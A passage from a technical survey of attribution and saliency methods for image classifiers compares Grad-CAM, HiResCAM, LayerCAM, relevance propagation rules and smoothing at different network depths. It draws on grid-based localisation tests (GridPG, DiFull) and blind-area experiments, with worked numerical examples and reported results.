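Whether smoothing makes a map more or less faithful therefore depends on the test. Mehrpanah and colleagues define an explanation gap as the difference between the network's own gradient and the gradient of the smoother function that a method implicitly explains. They estimate it from the change in a map's average frequency. On a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, the plain gradient had an average frequency of 0.390 in their units and a gap of zero by definition. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency to 0.286, a gap of 0.104, and Grad-CAM lowered it to 0.293, a gap of 0.097. All smoothing reduces faithfulness by this measure, but the smoothing of Muzellec and colleagues mostly improved faithfulness as measured by insertion minus deletion. Insertion minus deletion is more relevant to a user who wants to know which parts of a photograph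 supported the answer, because it changes whole groups of pixels by visible amounts.

Changing the network instead of the map avoids the choice. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained the same architecture with a version of ReLU whose corner is rounded off. The average frequency of its plain gradient was 0.202, about half that of the ReLU network, and the gap remained zero because the map was still the network's own gradient. SmoothGrad then had almost no noise left to remove. This is also the most direct evidence that kinks contribute to the noise. Kim and colleagues had found such evidence missing in 2019. The rounded networks matched the accuracy of the ReLU networks only because training stopped once they reached 60%. With longer training, the smoother networks were less accurate.

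## What each method keeps and loses at earlier layers

Grad-CAM does badly at shallow layers because it averages each channel's gradients over the whole layer, which removes real differences between one part of the image and another. The averaging also reduces noise, which is greatest in the gradients of shallow layers. At a 56 × 56 layer, the weight of each channel is a mean of 3,136 gradients. If the noise were independent between cells, it would be 56 times smaller in that mean than in a single cell.

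### Fur on a cat and on a dog

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and an intermediate layer has a channel that responds to fur. For simplicity, suppose the layer has only two cells, one on each animal, and the channel's activation is 1 in both. The gradient of the "cat" score is +3 at the cat's cell and −1 at the dog's. The gradients can differ because later layers combine fur with whatever is near it, so fur beside a cat's ears raises the "cat" score and fur beside a dog's muzzle lowers it.

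Grad-CAM averages the "cat" gradients, 3 and −1, to get 1, multiplies each activation by 1, and highlights both animals equally. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell and gets 3 and −1, or 3 and 0 once negative scores are set to zero. If the gradients for "dog" are −1 and 3, their mean is also 1, so Grad-CAM produces the same map for "dog" as for "cat". With gradients of 2 and −2, the mean would be 0 and the channel would contribute nothing to the Grad-CAM map, although it matters at both places.

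Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) explained in *There and Back Again* why Grad-CAM fails below the last convolutional layer. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of feature maps, with the same weights at every location. The weights depend on the class being explained, but the feature maps do not. If every feature map responds as strongly to a dog in the image as to a cat, no choice of weights can separate the two animals. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" can still differ, but only in how much weight each texture gets, and both animals have the same textures.

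Grad-CAM's use of weighted sums of activations can explain its failure at earlier layers only if those activations carry little information about the class. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier, which also can only form weighted sums, on the activations of each layer of VGG16 and ResNet50. Its accuracy generally rose with depth. In a localisation test on ResNet50, Grad-CAM at most earlier layers scored below a rule that always points at the centre of the image.

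Methods that don't average the gradient keep the difference between the two cells, though not always its sign. One of these is Rebuffi and colleagues' NormGrad, which in its basic form multiplies the length of a cell's gradient vector, taken across channels, by the length of its activation vector. For the single fur channel, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Score at each cell | Cat | Dog |
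|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient × activation | 1 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | Gradient × activation | 3 | −1 |
| LayerCAM | Positive part of gradient × activation | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient | Absolute gradient | 3 | 1 |
| NormGrad | Length of gradient × length of activation | 3 | 1 |

The plain gradient and NormGrad mark the dog faintly because they measure how much a cell matters in either direction. LayerCAM looks as good as HiResCAM here, but their results can differ when there are several channels. For example, suppose a cell has two channels, both with activation 1, and gradients of 3 and −4. HiResCAM adds the products to get −1, which means the cell lowers the class score. LayerCAM discards the −4 before adding and gives the cell 3, so it can highlight a cell that lowers the score overall.

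### Grad-CAM as a projection

How much Grad-CAM loses depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the image, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues worked out a bound. Put the gradients at a layer into a matrix $\mathbf{G}$ with one row for each of the $N$ cells and one column for each channel, and the activations into a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ of the same shape. Any method that multiplies activations by weights and adds over channels has a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$. For HiResCAM, $\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{G}$. For Grad-CAM,

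$$\mathbf{W} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{G},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This replaces every entry of a column by the column's mean. In geometric terms, it projects each channel's gradient onto a flat spatial pattern and drops whatever does not fit.

A small change $\Delta\mathbf{A}$ in the activations changes the class score by about $\langle \mathbf{G}, \Delta\mathbf{A}\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. With its weights held fixed, the total of the map (before any negative scores are removed) changes by $\langle \mathbf{W}, \Delta\mathbf{A}\rangle$. The two differ by at most

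$$\big|\langle \mathbf{G}, \Delta\mathbf{A}\rangle - \langle \mathbf{W}, \Delta\mathbf{A}\rangle\big| \;\le\; \lVert \mathbf{G}-\mathbf{W}\rVert\,\lVert \Delta\mathbf{A}\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

In the fur example, $\mathbf{G}$ is (3, −1) and Grad-CAM's $\mathbf{W}$ is (1, 1). If the activation rises by 0.1 at both cells, the score rises by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and Grad-CAM's weights also give 0.2. If the activation rises by 0.1 on the cat and falls by 0.1 on the dog, the score rises by 0.4, but Grad-CAM's weights give 0. Grad-CAM's weights therefore give the exact effect of strengthening a feature equally at every location, which is a poor guide to where in the image the feature mattered.

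A less wasteful summary of the gradient would let the data choose the spatial pattern. The singular value decomposition does this by writing $\mathbf{G}$ as a sum of components, each of which is one spatial pattern combined with one set of channel weights, in order of strength $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ Keeping the $r$ strongest components gives the smallest gap that any matrix of rank $r$ can reach:

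$$\lVert \mathbf{G}-\mathbf{W}\rVert = \sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \cdots}$$

Grad-CAM's matrix also has rank one, but its spatial pattern is fixed in advance to be flat, so its gap is at least as large as the gap left by the strongest component alone. The two gaps are equal only if the flat pattern is itself a strongest pattern. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues write in their abstract as if Grad-CAM did worse than any rank-one estimate, but their proof compares it only with the best one. A badly chosen spatial pattern could easily do worse than a flat one.

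At the end of a ResNet, global average pooling makes Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. Only the flat pattern is present there, so every truncated version also gives the same map.

HiResCAM is the limit in which nothing is cut off, so its gap is zero. Even so, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the truncated version gave better maps, measured by how strongly they concentrate on the annotated object. They divided the share of a map's total that falls on the object by the share of the image that the object covers, so a uniform map scores 1. At a single layer, the truncated version scored 2.19 on brain scans with tumours, against 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. On everyday photographs, the scores were 1.72, 1.63 and 1.53, in the same order.

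In real images, the strongest component held only 30–35% of the squared gradient, and the first five together held 63–69%. The methods still ranked in the same order for every number of components from one to five. Discarding much of the true gradient made the maps less accurate as first-order descriptions of the network but better at finding the object. The truncation may have removed both noise and the network's real use of surroundings outside the annotation, which cannot be distinguished using a localisation score.

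### Where HiResCAM's guarantee stops

Draelos and Carin promise that HiResCAM highlights only the locations the model used, but their proof covers only the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, with or without global average pooling in between. The class score is then

$$y = b + \sum_{p}\sum_{k} w_{pk}A_{pk},$$

with $p$ running over cells, $k$ over channels, and $b$ a constant. HiResCAM's score for cell $p$ is the inner sum, so the scores add up to $y - b$, and blanking a cell lowers the class score by exactly that cell's score.

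ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet end in this way, but VGG16 does not, because it has three fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for networks like VGG16, or for the earlier layers of any network. In 2020 they knew of no gradient-based method that did. The guarantee covers only the cells, not the pixels behind them.

A single ReLU can break the guarantee. Let the score be ReLU($a - b$), where $a = 3$ and $b = 1$ are the activations of two cells. The score is 2, the gradients are 1 and −1, and HiResCAM gives 3 and −1, which still add up to the score. But blanking the first cell leaves ReLU(−1) = 0, so the score falls by 2, not 3. The cell scores describe the network with each ReLU fixed in its current on or off state, and any change large enough to be of interest may switch some of them. Each further layer in the explained part adds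 more ReLUs that can switch.

Draelos and Carin's experiments meet the conditions of the guarantee. They removed the global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, since the methods would otherwise have agreed, and measured how far each map lay from the locations the model used on 1,449 photographs. The average distance was between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and the network, and always 0 for HiResCAM, because the HiResCAM map itself was the reference. The Grad-CAM distances show that averaging the gradients makes a real difference even at the last layer once the pooling is gone.

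Online workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made each one. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For these networks, the Grad-CAM map was provably less accurate, so viewers preferred it for qualities that the averaging had added.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, replaces the gradient with a rule for sharing out credit. The procedure starts with the class score as the relevance of the output unit. Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, layer by layer, and one can stop at any layer and read off a map. Under the basic rule, the shares are proportional to what each lower unit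 contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk}}\,R_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of lower unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ its weight towards upper unit $k$, and $R$ the relevance. The formula leaves out constant terms for simplicity.

In a ReLU network, this turns out to be a familiar method. Suppose that the relevance of each upper unit is its activation times its gradient, $R_k = a_k g_k$, as is true at the output. For an active unit, $a_k$ equals the denominator of the fraction, so the two cancel, leaving

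$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, g_k .$$

The sum over active units is the gradient at unit $j$, so the relevance one layer down is again activation times gradient. The same argument applies at each layer down to the pixels. Stopping at a convolutional layer and adding the relevances of all channels at each cell gives the HiResCAM map. Continuing to the pixels gives input times gradient, with the same noise.

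The other rules are designed to depart from the gradient. The epsilon rule adds a small positive constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, so that units with weak or contradictory inputs pass on less. The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before computing the shares, which favours supporting evidence. The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions, and the gamma rule approaches it as $\gamma$ grows.

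| Rule | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | 4.8 | 1.6 | −3.2 | 3.2 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 4 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 4 |
| Z-plus | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A fifth rule, alpha-beta, normalises positive and negative contributions separately, then subtracts $\beta$ times the negative shares from $\alpha$ times the positive ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule.

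Practitioners usually apply different rules at different depths. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for the very top of a network, because lower down it follows the gradient closely and becomes noisy. They use the epsilon rule for fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions, and gamma or alpha-beta for the lower convolutions. Gamma and alpha-beta favor positive contributions, which has the effect of crediting pixels in groups. They argue that this is more practical than establishing each pixel's separate positive or negative effect, which is hard to do through many nonlinear layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead assigns the gamma rule to the upper layers. Samek and colleagues' recommendation carries more weight, since their co-author Montavon was among those who proposed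 the rule.

The constant in the epsilon rule also controls how smooth the scores are. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied the rule to a small ReLU network with a fairly large constant of 0.1, and the scores resembled input times gradient but were more smoothly distributed.

Apart from the constant terms and what epsilon absorbs, relevance is conserved, so the scores at every layer add up to the class score. This doesn't determine how the relevance is divided, since three quite different divisions in the table all add up to 4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also points out that, under some rules, an input with no influence on the output can still receive relevance. This can happen when an input feeds two paths that cancel. Changing the input doesn't affect the score, but the z-plus rule follows only the positive path and so assigns the input relevance.

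### Trading detail for an overview

Relevance propagation can ignore the network's weights below a chosen layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) introduced this cut-off in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* because they wanted to compare a neural network with an older kind of classifier, built on hand-designed image descriptors, whose maps were necessarily coarse. Relevance follows the network's activations and weights as usual down to the cut-off. Below it, each unit divides its relevance evenly among all the positions in its receptive field.

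A map with a cut-off therefore explains the same part of the network as a map computed at the cut-off layer. The two maps differ in how the scores reach the pixels. Bilinear enlargement places a cell's score directly beneath the cell, while even division spreads it over the cell's receptive field, with more going to the centre for the same reason that the effective receptive field is bell-shaped. The result is blurrier than an ordinary overlay but gives a fairer idea of how far from the cell the evidence may lie. The procedure only makes sense for layers with a spatial layout. In a fully connected layer, every unit depends on the whole input, so even division produces a uniform map.

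Bach and colleagues saw different uses for the two kinds of map. Fine maps without a cut-off show which local cues a classifier responds to, such as the hard edges of cutlery for the class "dining table". Coarse maps show the general area it relies on. In one photograph of a chair, the fine map showed clearly that the older classifier followed the chair's structure, but this was difficult to tell from the coarse map. For large images of stained tissue, they suggested finding suspicious regions with a coarse map and checking the decision with a fine one. They based these conclusions on example images and did not measure which map was more accurate.

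### How positive-only rules lose the class

Maps from the z-plus rule are fine, clean and free of the speckle that spoils gradient maps, and they account for the whole network on paper. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, argued that they can nevertheless say almost nothing about its later layers. The rule multiplies the relevance vector by one matrix per layer:

$$R_0 = Z_1^{+} Z_2^{+} \cdots Z_L^{+}\, R_L .$$

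These matrices have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, provided that the sequence of matrices has a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed pattern, so the map at the bottom looks the same after scaling for display, whatever relevance enters at the top.

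The columns of a non-negative matrix are vectors that all point into the same quadrant and span a cone. Multiplying by another such matrix can only form non-negative combinations of these vectors, which lie inside the cone. The cone narrows with each layer until it is practically a line.

Consider a network with two units per layer, where each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other unit in that lower layer. If the relevance starts at (1, 0) for "cat", it becomes (0.75, 0.25) after one layer and about (0.5005, 0.4995) after ten. If it starts at (0, 1) for "dog", it becomes about (0.4995, 0.5005) after ten layers. The difference between the classes halves at every layer. If the shares are 1.5 and −0.5 instead, the difference doubles at every layer, and the "cat" vector is (512.5, −511.5) after ten. Total relevance is conserved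 in both cases because the shares add up to 1. Positive shares gradually remove the difference between classes, while shares of mixed sign preserve it but can amplify small differences, which is one way a map becomes noisy.

Real networks showed the same pattern. Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random relevance vectors back from the final layer and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. They used 200 images each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. The basic rule kept the vectors apart, as did DeepLIFT, which had given an uninformative patch low scores in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Nearly all the other modified rules brought the vectors to a similarity of at least 0.99. With the z-plus rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. Alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ also converged. Larger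 values could prevent convergence but made the maps rather noisy.

The converging methods therefore have low class sensitivity. When Sixt and colleagues explained a random class instead of the correct one, these methods produced almost identical maps. The maps also changed little when the researchers randomised the weights of later layers. Rebuffi and colleagues independently found low class sensitivity in Excitation Backprop, which uses the z-plus rule. On VGG16, its maps for the most and least likely classes had a correlation close to 1 at every layer they tested, including the deepest. This fits the theory, because convergence is fastest in fully connected layers, and relevance in VGG16 passes through three of them before it reaches the last convolution.

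Convolutions slow this convergence. A 1 × 1 filter mixes channels but not positions, so relevance converges separately at each location, and the total can still differ between locations. Larger filters overlap and spread the convergence across the image, though more slowly than fully connected layers do. Sixt and colleagues tested one version of the common practice of mixing rules by depth, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutions. On VGG-16, the later layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map, but the fine structure inside each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, where a few 3 × 3 filters cover most of the 7 × 7 grid, the combination did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

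A fine map from such a combination is close to a coarse, class-sensitive map laid over a fine, class-insensitive one. The crisp outline of an ear, for example, comes from shallow activations and would look much the same for any class. The map does resolve that detail, but much less of the explained network determines it than a pixel-level map suggests.

DeepLIFT offers the best evidence that the missing negative values cause the convergence. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged too. Contrastive versions of the positive rules, which compare the evidence for a class with the evidence against it, are more sensitive to class. But Sixt and colleagues object that these versions still converge in the lower layers, so a contrastive map depends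 on whatever small differences remain.

The same property also helps stability. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) studied how quickly the average of many maps converges, as when SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input. The constants in their bounds depend on the size of the network's weights for gradients and the epsilon rule, but not for alpha-beta rules.

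Non-negative matrices do not fully explain insensitive maps. Rectified Gradient, which Kim and colleagues proposed to reduce noise, and Guided Backpropagation also converged in the tests of Sixt and colleagues, although both use the network's ordinary signed weights and filter the signal between layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation, under milder assumptions, that covers these two methods and relevance propagation. It also cites an earlier finding that many such methods barely respond to changes in the weights but still do well in tests that hide parts of the image. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed for years because most test photographs contain a single object, and a map that traces its outline looks right whichever class it is meant to explain.

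## Experiments in which the possible evidence is known in advance

Annotations cannot show whether a map is right, even in a photograph with several objects, because the network may have used an object's surroundings. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by building the image or the network so that they know in advance where the evidence can be.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, ran such experiments at several depths of the same networks. Their study is the most direct test so far of the trade-off between how much of a network a map explains and how well it localises. They started with VGG11 and ResNet18, and the longer journal version added five more convolutional networks and another attribution method, relevance propagation.

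### Four photographs in one image

In the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), four photographs of different classes form a 2 × 2 grid of 448 × 448 pixels. The network processes the whole grid, and each attribution method explains the score of one of the four classes. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, so each should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the other three.

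Despite its name, GridPG ignores the highest point of the map, which is what the ordinary pointing game looks at. It measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the right photograph. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the score at pixel $p$, and $x_i$ is the photograph whose class the method explains, then

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}.$$

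A map whose attribution lies entirely on the correct photograph scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used 500 grids with four classes in each, which gave them 2,000 maps per method.

The formula is undefined when a map has no positive scores. Rao and colleagues count such a map as 0, while *DAVE* (2026), which uses GridPG on vision transformers, drops the whole grid. If this happened in 10 of 100 grids and the other 90 averaged 0.8, the first convention would give 0.72 and the second 0.8, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

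A more serious problem is that all four photographs can influence every class score, and similar classes share features. In one grid with two kinds of dog in opposite corners, occlusion marked both dogs when explaining the class of one, and the other dog did influence that class's score. A map can therefore get a low GridPG score even though it correctly shows what influenced the network. Rao and colleagues suspected that this was true of many of the worst maps in their study, which marked parts of the other photographs that looked like the class being explained.

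The GridPG score also depends on how the classifier was trained. *How to Probe* (2025) compares ordinary and binary cross-entropy losses for training the classification head and reports better GridPG scores with binary cross-entropy. For one transformer and one attribution method, the score rose by 15.7 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.8%. GridPG is best suited to comparing methods or depths within a single network.

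### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues changed the network to test whether an attribution method assigns importance to regions that cannot have affected the score. In their DiFull setting, each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the score for the top-left class depends only on the top-left photograph. This is stricter than blacking out the other photographs, because a network can respond to the shape and position of a black patch.

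They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner to catch methods that respond to the features of a class anywhere in the image. Such a method will mark both corners, but only one of them is connected to the score being explained.

DiPart is a milder version of DiFull. The network processes the whole grid at once, and each head pools only the cells that correspond to its own photograph. Receptive fields extend slightly into the neighbouring photographs, so some attribution across the border is legitimate. The results were very similar to those on DiFull except in a narrow strip along the borders, which was wider for maps further from the classifier.

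### The same methods at the same depth

Rao and colleagues computed every kind of map at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, and enlarged the coarse ones with bilinear interpolation. The table shows the main pattern for VGG19 and ResNet152.

| Method | GridPG at the input | GridPG at the last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients | Near chance | High, similar to Grad-CAM | Near perfect at all depths |
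| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Near chance | Still near chance | Near perfect at all depths |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | High | Credits the disconnected photograph |
| Relevance propagation, z-plus rule | High | High | Near perfect at all depths |
| Occlusion | Uneven | High | Near perfect at the input, slightly lower at deeper layers |

For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, changing only the layer at which the map is computed takes the GridPG score from almost useless to as good as any other method's, so the trade-off between resolution and faithfulness is real on this test. The result also affects the reputation of these two methods, which people often criticise as noisy and hard to read, usually based on maps computed at the input.

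Input times gradient and Grad-CAM must get the same GridPG score at the last layer of a ResNet, because the positive parts of their maps are identical there. In VGG19 their scores could have differed, so the match at that layer is an empirical finding.

Rao and colleagues then computed the average GridPG score at many depths in all seven networks. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient improved steadily from the input to the last layer. Grad-CAM scored poorly until close to the last layer and then rose sharply, as expected of a method that averages gradients over the whole layer. At the input of VGG19, Grad-CAM marked edges in all four photographs, whatever their class, and typically scored below a uniform map. Tests on CIFAR-10 gave similar patterns, with lower scores when the grid had nine photographs instead of four.

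The ranking reverses on DiFull. The gradients at the disconnected photographs are zero, so every method that multiplies by the local gradient assigns them no attribution, at any depth. The small losses at deeper layers come from enlarging the map, which spreads attribution across the border. Grad-CAM fails even at the last layer, where it usually works best. It applies each channel's weight at every position, so if the "butterfly" channels are active in both butterfly photographs, the map highlights both. If the two responded equally strongly, half the attribution would go to a photograph that could not have influenced the score. LayerCAM avoids this error by weighting each cell separately.

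Occlusion does well on DiFull because blanking a disconnected photograph does not change the score. It does slightly worse at deeper layers because of the patch size. When a patch of 5 × 5 cells straddles the border, hiding the part inside the connected photograph lowers the score, but the method also credits the part outside. RISE hides random parts of the input and credits whatever was visible when the score stayed high. It has the same problem on a larger scale and did poorly in all settings and at all depths, because regions that share a mask also share the credit.

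*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* reports much better results for RISE. It tested five networks, including one transformer, with a variant of GridPG that counts only pixels that reliably stay among the highest-ranked when noise is added to the image. RISE was among the best methods at both the input and the last layer. The results from the two versions of GridPG are compatible because the variant ignores the size of the scores and leaves out unstable pixels, while the original adds up every weak positive score that a random mask has left behind. At the input of ResNet-18, almost none of the plain gradient's pixels were stable, but most of the stable ones fell on the right photograph. Pixel gradients therefore seem to contain information about the right location that the ordinary GridPG score misses.

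### Smoothing a finished map

A simple calculation shows how GridPG can miss it. Suppose the score of every pixel is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and pixels in the right photograph have an extra 0.1. GridPG counts only positive values, and noise alone makes about half the pixels positive everywhere. The expected positive part is 0.451 per pixel in the right photograph and 0.399 in each of the others, which gives a score of

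$$\frac{0.451}{0.451 + 3 \times 0.399} \approx 0.27,$$

hardly better than chance. After averaging over blocks of 10 × 10 pixels, the noise is ten times smaller and the score rises to 0.48. With blocks of 100 × 100 pixels, it is 0.89. The underlying signal is the same in all three cases, but in the averaged maps positive and negative noise cancel before the formula discards the negative values.

Rao and colleagues did much the same with real maps. They smoothed finished maps at the input with a Gaussian filter $K$ pixels wide, with a standard deviation of $K/4$. On VGG19 with $K = 257$, smoothed Integrated Gradients scored higher on GridPG than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though the former method explained the whole network. The DiFull score of Integrated Gradients fell slightly because the filter spreads some attribution across the border.

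This is strong evidence that explaining more layers does not in itself prevent good localisation. The noise prevents it, and averaging can remove much of that noise, but it also removes detail. The last convolutional layer of VGG19 has one cell every 16 pixels, so a standard deviation of 64 pixels spans four cells, and the smoothed map was coarser than the Grad-CAM map it outperformed.

Smoothing also made the two methods succeed and fail on the same images. Rao and colleagues measured this by computing the rank correlation between the GridPG scores of smoothed input maps and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer.

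| Network and input map | Unsmoothed | $K=33$ | $K=65$ | $K=129$ | $K=257$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ResNet152, Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| VGG19, input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| ResNet152, input times gradient | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The correlations compare one score per map, so 0.78 means that when Grad-CAM localises badly on a grid, smoothed Integrated Gradients usually does too. The maps may still differ pixel by pixel. A natural explanation for the shared failures is that both maps reflect a real confusion in the network, but the two methods could also share a bias.

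Rao and colleagues offer a reason why smoothing works. In a ReLU network, the input-times-gradient scores of all pixels add up to the class score, apart from constant terms. If each part of the output depends mainly on a small area of the image, adding up the scores over an area of that size gives roughly that area's contribution. Their filter did clearly better than SmoothGrad in most comparisons, and it needs only one map instead of many. However, they gave SmoothGrad only 15 noisy copies per image, and its inventors had seen improvement up to about 50.

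The exception was input times gradient on ResNets, where smoothing barely helped. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which VGG19 lacks. It shifts each channel so that its average is near zero, and a constant term later in the network can make up for the shift. Take a feature with a value of 5, an average of 6 and a weight of 2, and ignore the rescaling. Without the shift, the feature contributes 10. With it, the next layer receives −1, the contribution becomes −2, and a constant of 12 restores the total:

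$$2 \times 5 = 2 \times (5 - 6) + 12.$$

Activation times gradient gives this feature −2. The 12 appears nowhere in the map, so smoothing cannot recover it. To test the idea, Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, and wider filters again brought no systematic improvement.

The comparison is good evidence that batch normalisation is responsible, but the explanation is incomplete for maps at the pixels. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the function the network computes, and one can merge a trained normalisation layer into the neighbouring convolution without changing that function. The sign changes in the example apply to maps computed just after the normalisation. At the pixels, the effect must come from what networks learn when trained with normalisation, perhaps a greater reliance on constant terms. Integrated Gradients may avoid the effect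 because its scores add up to the full change from the baseline, whatever constants the network contains, although smoothing did help it on ResNets.

### Why relevance propagation scores well at every depth

With some propagation rules, relevance propagation appears to escape the trade-off, with high GridPG scores from the input to the last layer. Rao and colleagues first used the z-plus rule in nearly all convolutional layers, then replaced it with the gamma rule at different strengths. With $\gamma$ at 0, 0.001 or 0.01, localisation was poor, especially at the input. At 0.1 and 0.25, which favour positive contributions more strongly, it was high at all depths on both VGG19 and ResNet152.

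Their explanation is that positive-only rules carry the signs of the last layer's relevance down to the pixels. Under such a rule, a deep cell with relevance 4 can pass down 3 and 1, but not 6 and −2, and a cell with relevance −4 passes down only negative amounts. If the last layer's positive relevance is on the right photograph, the input map's will be too. GridPG measures only where the positive relevance falls, so if the last layer scores well, the input map will too.

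A high score at the input is then weak evidence that the map accounts for the layers in between. This agrees with Sixt and colleagues' finding that positive-only rules lose the influence of later layers on fine structure. Rao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion themselves and call the treatment of negative contributions an open problem. The flat curve also may not hold on other tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that every method it tested depended strongly on the layer, and that the gamma rule did not do best at the first layer.

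Relevance propagation can also fail DiFull. Rao and colleagues inserted an extra linear layer with two units that each sum all the activations from the disconnected photographs. The units have opposite signs, so they cancel in the next layer and the network's output stays the same. Suppose the connected photograph contributes 10 and the disconnected ones add up to 90. The next layer receives 10 + 90 − 90 = 10. The z-plus rule ignores the −90 and divides the relevance in the ratio 10 to 90, so 90% goes to photographs that have no influence on the score. In their demonstration on VGG19, nearly all the attribution moved to the disconnected photographs. Input times gradient at the pixels would not change, because the network still computes the same function. The near-perfect DiFull score of relevance propagation therefore depends on how the network is implemented.

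### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

DiFull uses grids of photographs and a classifier with unusual heads. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, instead tested ordinary-sized images on a network trained from the start with a blind area. They removed the last max pooling from a VGG16, so that the final feature maps had 14 × 14 cells, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the classifier. The receptive fields of the remaining five rows reach well down the image, so only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

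The network was still a reasonable classifier. It chose the right ImageNet class 66.5% of the time, against 71.5% for the same network without the blind area. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. In one set they joined two photographs. For the other they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another. They measured the strength of the map in the strip as a share of its total strength,

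$$\mu = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{strip}} \rVert}{\lVert M \rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is again the square root of the sum of squared scores. The right answer is 0, and a uniform map would give $\sqrt{54/224} \approx 0.49$.

On the joined photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 0.227. Five of its variants, all with one weight per channel, ranged from 0.199 to 0.327. Eigen-CAM, which is based on the main pattern in the activations and does not depend on the class, reached 0.517, slightly worse than a uniform map. HiResCAM scored exactly 0. The generated images gave almost the same results, so the visible seam in the joined photographs did not cause these results.

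Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the error occurs in a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a max-pooling layer and a single linear layer that ignores the lower half of the image. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least a constant times the strength of the image patch beneath it, even in the ignored half. This happens because each channel's weight is an average of random numbers with mean zero, so the weighted sum of activations is as likely to be positive as negative, and the final ReLU keeps only the positive values. The proof shows that Grad-CAM has no safeguard against the error, but the trained network is better evidence that the error matters in practice.

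HiResCAM gets a perfect score but makes a different mistake. The gradient is zero in all nine disconnected rows of cells, so the enlarged map is blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image cannot affect the network's answer. The other pixels in the blank area can influence the answer through the receptive fields of the cells above. The map is therefore correct for the cells but misleading when laid over the photograph. A test that only measures credit in the strip that cannot affect the answer will not detect this mistake.

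### Digits beside an uninformative block

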